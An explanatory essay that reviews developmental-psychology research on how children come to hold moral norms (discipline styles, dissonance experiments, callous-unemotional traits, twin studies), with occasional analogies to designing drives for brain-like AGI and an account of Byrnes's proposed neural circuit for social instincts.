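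Psychologists call the threat "power assertion", the silence "love withdrawal" and the explanation "induction". Most parents mix them, for example by explaining the harm in a stern voice.

Any of these methods may stop her hitting, but they give her different reasons not to do it again. If she only fears punishment, she can hit when her father is out, whereas shame can affect her even when she is alone. *Adultcentrism in the moral instruction of Di Zi Gui* (2026) distinguishes obeying to avoid punishment, to avoid feeling ashamed or unworthy, and because one understands the reason for a rule. The text it discusses, a traditional Chinese one for children, warns that someone whose moral conduct suffers "brings shame to one's parents". A child who obeys out of shame has partly internalised the rule, but she may be thinking about herself rather than the boy she would have hit.

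### Hoffman's case for explaining

Hoffman argued that induction does the most to make a child hold a norm as her own. In *From Discipline to Internalization*, Hoffman (2012) takes the moral question to be whether someone about to harm another person holds back, or at least feels guilty afterwards and tries to help.

Hoffman thought a child who has hit a boy has to be a little upset before she will listen. If her father speaks too mildly, she goes on playing. If he shouts or smacks her, she becomes frightened or angry and thinks about what will happen to her. Between these extremes, she pays attention when he points out that the boy is crying and that she caused it. In Hoffman's theory, she feels guilty because the boy's tears distress her and she knows she is responsible for them. After many such scenes, just thinking about hitting someone brings back some of the guilt, and she can stop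 herself in time.

Hoffman also thought the rule comes to feel like the child's own because, when she works out what her father means, she remembers the idea for longer than she remembers who told her. If he frightens her with a threat instead, she remembers the threat and who made it.

Some evidence fits this account. In 1967 Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein found that middle-class American 12-year-olds tended to show more guilt if their mothers often used induction, and less if their mothers relied on power assertion. Love withdrawal had no consistent effect. They found few of these links in working-class families. In 1979 Zahn-Waxler and her colleagues found that toddlers made amends more often if their mothers explained the harm with strong feeling. Calm explanations had little effect, as we would expect if a child needs some arousal to listen.

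A study by Julia Krevans and John Gibbs (1996) gave more mixed support. Children whose parents used induction were more helpful, and differences in empathy statistically explained the link. But mothers' expressions of disappointment were especially strongly linked to children's helpfulness. Disappointment appeals to the wish for approval, so explanations may work partly through a drive other than empathic distress.

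These studies are also correlational. A girl who is easily upset by other people's pain is easy to reason with, so her parents may explain more and shout less. The claim about moderate arousal is especially hard to test, since the right amount differs from child to child. If researchers decide what counted as moderate only after seeing who behaved well, they can make the theory fit any result.

The evidence that harsh discipline does harm has similar weaknesses. *Equifinality and multifinality in developmental paths to a hostile mindset* (2026) describes research on two large groups of preschool children. Those whose parents reported harsh discipline more often assumed that other people meant them harm. Such a child may hear even a reasonable explanation as an attack. But in another large study, negative parenting that researchers observed in the first three years did not predict the tendency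 to assume harmful intent.

### The forbidden toy

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides how severe a threat is. Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, tested 22 children aged about four at Harvard's preschool. An experimenter the children knew well had each child rank five toys by choosing between every possible pair. He then put her second favourite on a table, told her not to play with it and left the room for ten minutes.

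In the mild version, the experimenter said he would be annoyed if the child played with the toy. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was just a baby. Each child went through both versions, about 45 days apart.

Nobody played with the forbidden toy under either threat. The experimenter then asked the children to rank the toys again. Some weeks later he tested 11 of them once more, but this time he made no threat and simply took the toy away with him. The number of children whose liking for the toy changed was:

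| Condition | Liked it more | No change | Liked it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat (22 children) | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat (22 children) | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| No threat, toy taken away (11 children) | 7 | 4 | 0 |

Children seem to like a toy more when they can't play with it, and the severe threat did nothing to prevent this. The mild threat made some of them like it less. Forty-five days after their first session, five of the 11 children who had started with the mild threat ranked the toy lower, compared with two of the 11 who had started with the severe one. That difference could easily be due to chance.

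Jonathan Freedman then tested whether children would still leave a forbidden toy alone weeks later, in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965). Robert Cialdini describes the results in *Influence*, his book on persuasion. Freedman told boys aged seven to nine that it was wrong to play with an expensive battery-powered robot. He warned 22 of them that he would be very angry and would have to do something about it if they did, and gave another 22 no such warning. In each group, 21 boys left the robot alone while he was out of the room.

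About six weeks later, a woman who never mentioned Freedman took the boys back to the room for a drawing test and told them they could play with any of the toys. Of the boys who played with a toy, 77% of those who had heard the severe threat chose the robot, compared with 33% of the others. Freedman also threatened some boys but stayed in the room, so they had little chance to disobey. For them, the severity of the threat made little difference later, which suggests that resisting temptation themselves mattered.

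Aronson and Carlsmith had predicted their result from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people dislike holding two conflicting beliefs and will change one to end the conflict. A girl who obeys a severe threat knows why she left the toy alone. With a mild threat, she has less reason to have left it alone, so she decides that she did not want it very much. The textbook chapter *changing attitudes by changing behavior* suggests another explanation, that children infer what they want from what they do. A boy who leaves the robot alone when nobody has threatened him may conclude that he is someone who keeps rules.

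A simpler possibility is that the severe threat made the rule seem to depend on Freedman, so that it no longer applied once he had gone. This would fit Hoffman's idea that threats draw attention to the person making them. But empathic distress cannot explain the result, because playing with the robot hurt nobody. The boys who kept the rule seem to have done so just because an adult had told them that playing with the robot was wrong, without explaining any harm or pressing them too hard.

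Mark Lepper (1973) reported that children who had resisted a toy under a mild threat later cheated less in an unrelated game, which suggests that the effect of a mild threat can spread to other rules. But these experiments were small, and Freedman tested only boys. *When Replication Fails* notes that research on dissonance has often used too few participants.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports a related experiment run in dozens of laboratories. Students wrote essays in favour of higher tuition fees, which they opposed. Dissonance theory predicts that students who feel free to refuse will change their minds more than those who have to write the essay. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that having a choice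 made no difference. This weakens the usual explanation of the toy experiments more than it weakens their results, because the students were adults and nobody threatened them. Mild threats probably work better later on in at least some situations, but how much better is uncertain.

A simple reinforcement learner would not behave like Freedman's boys. It would avoid the toy robot more strongly if it expected a larger penalty for touching it. A small penalty would give it no reason to like the robot less. For a mild threat to work better than a severe one, a machine would need something more, such as a reward for thinking of itself as someone who keeps rules.

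### Willing and grudging obedience

Grazyna Kochanska, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, has followed several groups of children to find out which ones keep rules when nobody is watching. She distinguishes committed compliance, in which a child eagerly adopts her parent's goal, from situational compliance, in which she cooperates only while the parent keeps pressing. Two girls may both put their toys away, but one does it cheerfully after a single request and the other stops whenever her mother looks away.

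Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001), in *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, studied 108 children whose mothers asked them to keep doing something dull in one situation and not to do something enjoyable in another. The researchers then watched the children when they were alone. Those who had shown more committed compliance kept their mothers' rules better, both at the time and later, even when the researchers accounted for how forceful the mothers were. Situational compliance did not predict rule-keeping.

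As in other studies of guilt and shame, the Iowa researchers test children with games that are almost impossible to win without cheating and with objects rigged to break. But they count looking away as a sign of guilt, along with confession and apology, because toddlers show such a mix of feelings that guilt and shame are hard to separate.

*Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation* (Kochanska and Aksan, 2006) reviews three studies of about 100 families each. Children of forceful mothers showed less guilt and broke more rules when alone, even after the researchers adjusted for how defiant the children were. Children who eagerly copied their mothers in their second and third years had more mature consciences at age four. So did children who had warm, cooperative relationships with their mothers, seemingly partly because they enjoyed their mothers' company.

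Attachment and imitation may therefore begin to affect moral behaviour when a child obeys willingly. But the child also needs to be able to restrain herself. Children who did this well in laboratory tasks also kept more rules, and some of them may look willing mainly because obeying is easy for them. The meta-analysis *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* (2018) notes that it can be hard to tell why a child is obeying.

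Research outside Iowa supports part of the sequence. *From compliance to self-regulation*, which used data on 1,364 children, found that they progressed from situational to committed compliance and then to self-regulation. Many children may obey grudgingly at first and willingly only later, so grudging obedience at two doesn't mean a child will never accept a rule.

### Fearful and fearless children

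Hoffman's theory implies that the same telling-off should affect children differently. A gentle "No hitting" may be enough to worry a fearful girl but not a bold one. The bold girl's father could raise his voice until she took notice, but by then she might be too angry to care what he was telling her. Kochanska predicted that fearless children would instead develop a conscience by wanting to cooperate with a parent whose company they enjoyed.

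In *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments*, Kochanska (1997) tested this with 103 children aged two and three, and most of them again at four and five. Among fearful children, gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience at four. Among fearless children, secure attachment and a responsive mother predicted it at four and five. Kochanska acknowledged that the results supported her model less well at five. A later analysis that measured how much children sweated in response to emotional material, instead of how fearfully they behaved, found a similar pattern.

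The part about fearless children has held up better. In *Children's Fearfulness as a Moderator of Parenting in Early Socialization* (2007), Kochanska, Aksan and Joy reported two studies in which a good relationship with their mothers predicted how well fearless children turned out. The second study also included fathers, but a good relationship with the father had no comparable effect. For fearful children, the main finding was that those with forceful fathers turned out worse.

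The relationship may also change how children understand discipline. Herbert, Kim and Kochanska (2025), in *Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control*, observed how forcefully parents in 102 families controlled their children when the children were four and a half. At eight, the children answered questions about how much they could trust and rely on each parent. Forceful control predicted worse behaviour and weaker acceptance of adult values at ages 10 to 12 only among children with a less positive view of the parent who used it. A second study, of 200 families, found the same pattern for mothers but not for fathers.

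A child who trusts her father may take his sharp "No!" as a sign that he is worried about someone, while one who distrusts him may think he is just being mean. This could help explain why attachment alone predicts behaviour so weakly. Kochanska and Aksan report that secure attachment at 14 months did not by itself predict conscience at four and a half, but gentle parenting predicted conscience less well in insecurely attached children.

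Findings like these, in which one factor changes the effect of another, often fail to replicate. Herbert and her co-authors cite a large project that repeated published psychology experiments and reproduced only 8 of 37 such effects, compared with 23 of 49 simpler ones. Most of the evidence on fearful and fearless children also comes from Kochanska's own laboratory, and many of the families were White volunteers from the same part of Iowa.

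If she is right, a brain-like AGI might not need to fear punishment, provided it enjoyed cooperating with its teachers. But the fearless children she studied were only less fearful than the others, and they had the other human drives too. Ordinary discipline also has little effect on a few children.

### Working out norms without being told

The psychologist Elliot Turiel thinks such accounts overstate the role of parents. In his view, children construct moral judgements from their own experience of harm. A girl knows that being hit hurts, and she sees other children cry when someone hits them. She can work out from this that hitting is wrong without an adult telling her, but she can't work out in the same way that she should sit down to eat her snack, because standing up harms nobody.

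Turiel and other researchers found that young children treat moral rules and conventions differently. From about age three, many say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that eating a snack standing up would be fine if there were no rule against it. If they had only absorbed what adults forbid, we would expect them to treat both rules as depending on adults.

Younger children may also respond differently to harming others. *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* found that children complied immediately in 59% of situations where they might harm someone, 42% where they might hurt themselves, and 46% involving practical matters such as making a mess. The difference remained when the analysis excluded situations where mothers physically intervened. But mothers may have sounded more serious about harm to others, so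 the children could have been responding to their mothers' voices as well as to the victim.

Harm does not explain every moral norm. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues (1993) asked people in Brazil and the United States about acts that offended them but hurt nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Many people, especially poorer ones, thought such acts were wrong everywhere, not just against local custom. Children are unlikely to learn this by watching someone get hurt.

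The child in Turiel's account also needs drives. She has to care about the boy's pain for it to count as a reason against hitting him, and much of her understanding comes from having felt pain herself. A machine that had never felt pain could learn from watching a playground that hitting causes crying without caring about the child who was hit.

In his book *Rational Rules* (2021), the philosopher Shaun Nichols proposed a different kind of learning, in which children infer what a rule covers from examples, much as a statistician would. For instance, a girl whose parents tell her off for knocking over a block tower might wonder whether the rule covers only towers she knocks over or also those she fails to save.

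Suppose a narrow rule forbids a child from doing four kinds of things, and a wide rule also forbids four kinds of failing to prevent harm. If adults are equally likely to mention any kind of violation, each example that fits both rules has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the wide one. After five examples, all about things she did, the evidence favours the narrow rule by 2 to the power of 5, or 32 to 1. If she started out thinking the rules equally likely, she should be about 97% sure of the narrow one.

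Nichols and his colleagues studied recordings of parents talking to children and found that the parents' examples were overwhelmingly about what someone had done, not what someone had allowed to happen. They also taught adults invented rules with similar examples, and most adults inferred narrow rules. This is a good explanation of how children can learn fairly precise rules from being told off a few times. It is less certain that small children reason this way, since the experiments on invented rules tested adults.

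Nichols's learner still has to know which behaviour adults object to, and a child who watches her parents' faces for approval will learn this quickly. She also needs a reason to follow the rule. Three-year-olds seem ready to treat what people do as what everyone ought to do, but their protests at a puppet do not show that they would give up a toy truck to obey a rule.

The two theories also predict different things about a child who grows up among violent adults. If everyone around her hits people who annoy them and nobody objects, statistical learning would lead her to infer that hitting is allowed. Turiel would still expect her to see something wrong with hitting, because the victims cry, but only if their crying bothers her.

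## What happens when a drive is weak, missing or of another species

Some children seem hardly bothered when another child cries, even though their parents scold, explain and comfort much as other parents do. If upbringing depends on the child's drives, these children should be harder to teach. An animal with different drives should also turn out differently from a child, even if raised in a human home.

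### Callous-unemotional traits

Among children with serious behaviour problems, those with callous-unemotional traits, such as low guilt and low empathy, tend to be more aggressive and to stay antisocial for longer. Adult psychopathy involves similar traits. But *Understanding the development of psychopathy* (Viding and McCrory, 2017) advises against calling any child a psychopath, because the traits can change during childhood and nobody can be sure how a given child will turn out.

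Researchers study twins to estimate how much of the variation in these traits among children comes from genes. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Let G be the part of the variation that comes from genes and S the part that comes from surroundings the twins share, such as their home. If these surroundings make both kinds of twins equally alike, identical twins should correlate at G + S and fraternal twins at G/2 + S. Doubling the difference between the two correlations gives G.

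Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026), in *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits*, analysed parents' ratings of 13,486 British seven-year-olds. The ratings correlated at .65 for identical twins and .37 for fraternal twins. Genes therefore account for 2 × (.65 − .37), or .56, of the variation, and shared surroundings for .65 − .56, or .09. The remaining .35 comes from experiences that only one twin had and from measurement error. The team's more elaborate model gave similar figures of 59% for genes, 7% for shared surroundings and 34% for the rest. Among 1,196 American children from poorer neighbourhoods, genes accounted for 51%, and shared surroundings had no detectable effect.

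Essi Viding and her colleagues had earlier studied the most extreme children among 3,687 pairs of twins, in *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005). Antisocial behaviour seemed very strongly genetic in children who were also callous. In other antisocial children, genes and shared surroundings both seemed to matter moderately. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* lists the genetic estimates as 81% for the callous children and 30% for the others. The difference is less certain than these figures suggest, because the first could be as low as 50% and the second as high as 70%.

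*Genetics of Callous-Unemotional Behavior in Children* (Viding, Price and colleagues, 2013) used DNA from unrelated children and estimated the genetic influence at close to zero, although twin analysis of the same group of children gave a high figure. The DNA method picks up only common genetic variants whose effects add together, so rare variants or combinations of genes might explain the gap. The twin method might also exaggerate the role of genes, for example if parents treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins.

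Even if the twin estimates are right, parents can still influence these children. Takahashi, Pease and colleagues found in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (2020) that British children's scores at seven correlated at only .31 with their scores at 16. They also describe adoption studies in which children of antisocial biological parents were more likely to become callous, but less so if their adoptive parents were warm.

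Some callous children may also have started life with ordinary drives. Tomlinson's team found that experiences the twins did not share contributed more to callousness in anxious children, and in the British sample genes contributed less. This fits the idea that some children become callous in response to trauma or neglect.

The questionnaires make it harder to tell a weak drive from a failed upbringing. Mothers in the British study rated whether their child was considerate and felt guilty after doing something wrong, but parents also try to teach these traits. To find out whether a drive is weak, researchers need to measure how children react to other people's distress.

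### When crying teaches less

The psychologist James Blair thinks most children learn not to hit partly because a victim's fear and sadness are unpleasant to see. He proposes in *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy* (2007) that the amygdala links the act of hitting with this unpleasantness. When a child later thinks of hitting someone, part of her prefrontal cortex uses that link to steer her away from it. If another child's tears have little effect on her, she has less to learn from, and her father's "Look, you've hurt him" does not help much.

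Blair supports this with evidence that psychopathic people have weaker bodily reactions to others' distress and are worse at recognising sad and frightened faces. *Association of Callous Traits with Reduced Neural Response to Others' Pain* (Lockwood, Sebastian and colleagues, 2013) reports brain scans of children with conduct problems, taken while they looked at pictures of people in pain. The more callous children responded less in regions that other studies had linked to empathy.

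Larger comparisons have given more mixed results. Berluti, Ploe and Marsh (2023), in *Emotion processing in youths with conduct problems*, combined 23 brain-imaging studies of 606 young people with conduct problems and 459 without. Those with conduct problems had a weaker response in the right amygdala, but among them, callousness did not predict how weak it was. *Atypical Neural Responses During Face Processing in Female Adolescents With Conduct Disorder* cites a meta-analysis in which people with psychopathy had trouble recognising emotions in general. So people with psychopathy may well be less sensitive to distress, but perhaps not in the specific way Blair proposed.

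### Discipline that matters less to the child

In 2005 David Hawes and Mark Dadds reported on 56 boys, about six years old on average, whose parents took a ten-week course for their sons' conduct problems. The parents learned to praise and reward good behaviour and to use time-out, which means making a child sit somewhere dull for a few minutes. Rewards worked about equally well for callous boys and the others. Time-out upset the callous boys less and worked less well for them, even when their parents used it correctly.

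Later studies of time-out have had conflicting results. Kimonis, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Affective and Behavioral Responses to Time-Out in Preschool Children With Conduct Problems*, observed 87 children aged about five. The callous children were calmer when their parents put them in time-out, but they behaved no worse there and did not have to stay longer. By the observed session, the children had had at least three weeks of this discipline, and most obeyed well enough to avoid time-out.

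A gentler version of time-out does not seem to help either. *Fewer but Worse* (2026) tested 46 children aged seven to 12 at a summer treatment programme. The more callous children cooperated less with standard time-outs, which got longer if a child misbehaved. In the gentler version, children could shorten a ten-minute time-out to five minutes by cooperating, and staff asked them supportive questions. The children were more aggressive and less cooperative in this version, perhaps because it made the rules seem negotiable.

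Fleming, Neo and colleagues (2022), in *Parent Training Adapted to the Needs of Children With Callous–Unemotional Traits*, tried relying more on warmth and reward. They randomly assigned 43 families, each with a callous child aged three to seven, to a standard course or an adapted one. In the adapted course, therapists coached the parents to be more affectionate, added tokens for good behaviour to the time-out routine, and helped the children recognise and respond to distress. The children improved equally in both courses. Over the next three months, those in the adapted course mostly kept their gains, while those in the standard course lost some. The trial was small and cannot show which of the changes helped.

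Callousness itself may also decrease. In *Stability and malleability of callous-unemotional traits during treatment for childhood conduct problems*, Hawes and Dadds found that some boys' callousness scores fell after their parents were trained. *Possible Interventions for Preventing the Development of Psychopathic Traits* describes a trial with 66 families in which the children's psychopathy scores fell by 0.95 standard deviations after parent training at home, and were still almost as low 20 months later. Parents who have worked hard on a course may be inclined to see an improvement, but the fall in callousness was linked to reductions in mothers' harsh and inconsistent discipline.

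Callous children often still have more conduct problems than other children after treatment because they had more to begin with, even when they benefit as much. Thøgersen, Bjørnebekk and colleagues (2021), in *Callous-Unemotional Traits Do Not Predict Functional Family Therapy Outcomes for Adolescents*, found no link between callousness and the results of family therapy in 407 teenagers, though the study had no untreated group.

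Weak empathic distress therefore seems to make moral upbringing harder but not impossible. Parents can still use rewards and affection, much as Kochanska found with fearless children. But a child who stops hitting because she earns tokens loses her reason not to hit when the tokens stop, unless she has also come to care about her parents' approval or the other child.

### Knowing a rule without caring about it

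A callous child might not learn what is wrong, or she might know and not care. Researchers have tried to find out which by giving psychopathic adults the test Turiel used with children. Participants judge whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it.

In 1995 Blair tested ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals. The other patients mostly distinguished harmful acts from breaches of convention, but the psychopaths did not. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that the psychopaths were surprisingly strict, tending to say that even conventional offences would be wrong whatever anyone said. Blair theorised that they lacked the normal reaction to a victim's distress, which makes harming someone feel different from talking in class. But they may also have wanted to look reformed to the people who could recommend their release.

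Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) removed that advantage. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts and told them that half were acts most people would consider wrong even if no rule forbade them. A prisoner who called everything wrong would therefore get only half the answers right. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well prisoners did, but intelligence and some components of psychopathy did.

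Aharoni's result is more convincing, because his sample was larger and the prisoners gained nothing by sounding strict. But his prisoners had to predict what other people thought, which they could do without agreeing. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that asked some participants whether they found an act acceptable and others whether society would. People high in psychopathy answered both questions differently from the rest, so they may have slightly inaccurate knowledge of society's standards as well as different standards of their own.

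Still, most psychopaths probably know perfectly well that hitting is wrong, whether or not they mind doing it.

### Early damage to the prefrontal cortex

Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described a young woman and a young man whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged in infancy. She was hit by a car at 15 months, and he had a tumour removed at three months. Both grew up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings turned out well.

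When the girl was three, her parents noticed that punishment hardly affected her. She later stole, lied, attacked people and neglected her own baby. The man also stole, was sometimes violent and took no responsibility for his child. Neither seemed to feel guilty. Both had roughly normal intelligence, but they reasoned about moral dilemmas like much younger people and thought mainly about avoiding punishment.

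People who suffer similar damage as adults often make terrible decisions too, but they can usually still explain what is right. Anderson and his colleagues concluded that the two patients had never learned the rules properly. In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues studied a larger but still small group of patients whose damage occurred in childhood or adolescence. These patients were more willing than others to approve of breaking rules or hurting people for their own benefit. Patients whose damage occurred in adulthood rejected such acts about as often as healthy people did.

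Two cases are too few to show how often early damage has this effect, and doctors would have had little reason to refer a patient who grew up kind and reliable. The damage also affected much more than social feeling. In a card gambling game, both of Anderson's patients kept choosing packs that paid well at first but lost money overall, and their skin showed no sign of nervousness before a risky choice. They seemed unable to use past punishment of any kind to guide a decision.

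In Byrnes's terms, the prefrontal cortex belongs to the learning subsystem, so these patients may have had normal drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem. If so, their parents' frowns may have felt unpleasant at the time but taught them little. A brain-like AGI could fail in the same way if it had a good reward function but its learning system didn't connect the rewards with its later plans.

### Animals raised by people

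In 1931 the American psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg brought home a seven-month-old chimpanzee called Gua and raised her alongside their ten-month-old son, Donald. For nine months they dressed, cuddled and scolded them both the same way.

Gua learned to eat with a spoon and to obey simple requests sooner than Donald did. She became strongly attached to Winthrop and panicked when he left her. After a scolding, she would try to make up with a kiss. By the end she responded to about 95 spoken phrases, compared with Donald's 107. But she never learned to say a word, and Donald was the better imitator, even copying the barks she made when she saw food.

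Gua seems to have had enough of the right drives to be obedient, including a strong attachment and some wish to reconcile. But she was only one chimpanzee, and she went back to a research colony at about 16 months, long before anyone could tell whether she would keep a rule when nobody was watching. Chimpanzees also mature faster than children, so her early lead over Donald is weak evidence of how teachable she was.

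Wolves and dogs allow a better comparison, because researchers can raise several of each. József Topál and colleagues (2005) adapted the Strange Situation for four-month-old, hand-reared wolf and dog puppies. The dogs clearly preferred their human caregiver to a stranger, while the wolves treated the two people much the same. Since both groups of puppies had grown up with intensive human care, the researchers attributed the difference to domestication.

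Christina Hansen Wheat and colleagues (2022) got a different result. They raised 10 wolves and 12 dogs identically from 10 days old and tested them at 23 weeks. The wolves preferred the familiar person as much as the dogs did, and her presence seemed to calm them when they were stressed. Perhaps wolves need more time, or perhaps individual wolves differ and the small samples happened to include different kinds.

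The evidence is clearer that dogs are friendlier than wolves to strangers. Hannah Salomons and colleagues (2021) compared 44 dog puppies with 37 wolf puppies. The wolves had lived in almost constant contact with people, while the dogs had spent more time with their mothers and littermates. Even so, the dogs were 30 times more likely to approach a stranger. So some wolves may be able to love the person who raised them, but upbringing does not easily extend that feeling to other people.

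### Do parents matter at all?

Twin and adoption studies raise a different doubt, about whether parents have much influence even on ordinary children. Thomas Bouchard and colleagues (1990) reported that identical twins' personality scores correlated at about .5 whether the twins had grown up together or apart. Unrelated children raised in the same adoptive family are hardly more alike in personality as adults than strangers are. Most of the environment's effect seems to come from things siblings do not share.

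Antisocial behaviour is a partial exception. Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman (2002) combined 51 twin and adoption studies and estimated that shared surroundings account for about 20% of the differences in antisocial behaviour between children, 16% between adolescents and 9% between adults. Family seems to have some effect on how a child behaves towards others, but the effect shrinks as the child grows up.

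The American writer Judith Rich Harris used such findings to argue, in a 1995 paper and then in her book *The Nurture Assumption* (1998), that children learn how to behave outside the home mainly from other children. Her best example was that the children of immigrants usually end up speaking like their friends, even if their parents keep a strong accent. Harris thought that children learn separate ways of behaving at home and elsewhere, and that the ones they learn among their peers last into adulthood.

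This is persuasive for accents, but parents' choice of neighbourhood and school influences which peers a child meets. Siblings usually share both, so if peers shaped them strongly, we might expect them to be more alike than they are. Harris replied that siblings often join different groups or play different roles in them. That is possible, but it makes her theory harder to test.

Even if Harris was right, children would still need social drives. A girl who speaks like her classmates has to notice how they speak and want to fit in. On Harris's account, parents have less influence and other children, who may be worse teachers, have more.

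The twin studies also cannot show that parents have little effect on whether a child accepts a norm at all, because they measure only differences between people. Nearly every family in these studies lives in a society that teaches children not to hit. Suppose this teaching raises a child's self-control score by 20 points, and everything else gives scores a standard deviation of 10 points, or a variance of 100. If every family teaches the norm, the teaching adds nothing to the variance, and a twin study will estimate its effect as zero. If one family in ten did not teach it, the teaching would add 20² × 0.1 × 0.9, or 36, to the variance. Shared surroundings would then account for 36 out of 136, or about 26%, even though the teaching was no more effective.

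Adoption studies cover an even narrower range of care, because agencies screen out the worst homes. The range was much wider in the research on Bucharest's institutions, and the differences between groups of children were large.

These methods also can't detect a drive that is equally strong in everyone. If every child disliked hearing others cry to the same degree, the dislike would contribute nothing to heritability, however much children's morality depended on it. Twin studies also tend to count a joint effect of genes and family as genetic. If a warm home helps only children with a particular genetic risk, identical twins in such a home will resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, and the calculation will treat the difference as genetic.

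Behaviour can change greatly when a whole society changes. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimated that homicide in Western Europe fell from more than 20 killings a year per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages to about one in the twentieth century. Better policing and medicine explain some of that fall, and nobody knows how much came from the way people raised their children. But the fall was far too large and fast for genetic change to be a likely explanation, and a twin study in any one of those centuries would not have detected it.

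## A proposed circuit for sympathy and approval

Studies of children and animals can suggest that a drive exists and how strong it is, but a programmer would also need to know how it works. Suppose an aunt implies that her niece is spoilt, and the niece feels hurt. The niece understood the remark using concepts she had learned over years, and an inborn circuit made it hurt, so something in her brain must connect those concepts to that circuit.

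Steven Byrnes tries to explain that connection in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). He first published it in 2024 and rewrote large parts of it in May 2026.

### Why the connection is hard to make

Byrnes pictures a person's knowledge as a vast number of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Genes that specified only a region of the cortex would not solve the symbol grounding problem. For example, a girl may feel very different when she learns that one classmate likes her than when she learns that another does, even though both pieces of news involve the same kinds of data.

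A learning process could connect the remark to the hurt only if it sometimes received a reliable signal that now was the time to feel hurt. Part of the symbol grounding problem is therefore explaining where that signal comes from.

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes argues that the wish for approval is inborn. Denying this would avoid the problem, since children might instead learn to want approval because it brings them treats. He says that children crave admiration very early, even when it gets them nothing. He himself would be more pleased to hear that the actor Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him. The wish also seems to exist in every culture, but its strength varies a lot between people. If people learned it only because it was useful, he would expect nearly everyone to pick it up, as nearly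 everyone learns to scratch an itch with a fingernail. These are everyday observations, though, and a learned wish for approval might persist after the treats stop.

Genes might also supply detectors for other people's expressions, so that seeing a frown is directly unpleasant. Byrnes doubts that this is the main explanation, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. But a blind child could rely on tones of voice, so the evidence from blind people does not rule out inborn detectors for emotion. Byrnes also concedes that the cortex might not learn from scratch, in which case the problem he is trying to solve would largely disappear.

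### From seeing a person to thinking of one

Byrnes starts with crude inborn detectors in the brainstem. One responds to small things that skitter like spiders, so it also reacts to centipedes and can miss an odd-looking spider that keeps still. He thinks nearly all animals also have detectors for their own species, because nearly all treat their own kind differently, for instance when mating, fighting or huddling together. In humans, these detectors would respond to faces, ways of walking, voices and touch. When one fires, it triggers what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex, which briefly and involuntarily turns attention to the other person.

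The detectors respond only to what a child can currently see, hear or feel. Byrnes adds short-term predictors to explain how she can react to someone who is not there. These are small learning circuits, which he places mostly in and around the amygdala. Each one uses part of what is going on in the child's mind to predict the signal the steering subsystem will produce, then adjusts itself to reduce the difference between its prediction and the actual signal.

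A trained predictor's output can set off the reaction by itself, which is how a child can fear a spider she cannot see. In the same way, thinking about her mother can set off the social attention reflex while her mother is at work.

A commenter objected that such a predictor would attach fear to everything the child was thinking about at the time, so if a spider landed on an exercise bike, she would become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes agreed that she would, but only very slightly. One scare would make her a little afraid of the bike, the basement and the dim light, and she might not notice the fear when she met any of them separately. Spiders on five bikes in five different places would make her noticeably afraid of bikes, and many uneventful encounters with bikes would remove that fear.

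### Learning to recognise a feeling

The child needs a predictor that recognises feelings before she can react to other people's, and Byrnes thinks she trains it on herself. Her cortex receives signals from inside her body, such as a racing heart, and sorts them into concepts. The predictor learns which of those concepts are active when her steering subsystem produces pleasure, for example. Byrnes calls the predictor an interoceptive concept finder, since interoception is the sense of the body's own state. He compares it to a linear probe, a simple program that AI researchers train to find out how a neural network represents a concept.

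This training works only while the child is paying attention to her own feelings. When she is absorbed in a story about a furious hero, her concept of rage may be active while she is calm or only mildly angry. If the predictor learned from such moments, it would gradually lose the link between the concept of rage and real rage. Byrnes therefore proposes that the steering subsystem turns off this predictor's learning unless her attention is on her own body. The steering subsystem can also direct her attention there, as it does when an insect bite itches.

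Byrnes argues that attention jumps around many times a second and that people rarely notice the gaps, so most would say they are aware of their bodies and surroundings all the time. Experiments on change blindness, in which people miss large changes to a scene in front of them, support him on vision. He assumes that attention to the body has similar gaps.

### Using one's own feelings to read someone else's

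Suppose the girl's mother turns to her and smiles. The social attention reflex directs the girl's attention to her mother and, for a fraction of a second, away from her own body. During that moment, her concepts of feelings don't have to match what she feels herself, so the ones that best fit her mother become active. She has learned from her own experience that smiling goes with pleasure, so the smile weakly activates her concept of pleasure, which triggers the predictor trained on her own pleasure.

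A gate in the steering subsystem lets this response through only while the reflex is active, so the steering subsystem can treat the response as a sign of how somebody else feels. The predictor does not learn at that moment, because the girl is not attending to her own body. If it did, it would register an error whenever someone else was pleased and she was not, and it would eventually stop responding to other people's smiles.

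Byrnes thinks this solves the symbol grounding problem for other people's feelings. The girl's own feelings have already fixed the meaning of a predictor's output, so the hardwired circuit only needs that output at a moment when she is thinking about someone else. It does not have to find the thought "Mum is pleased" in the cortex.

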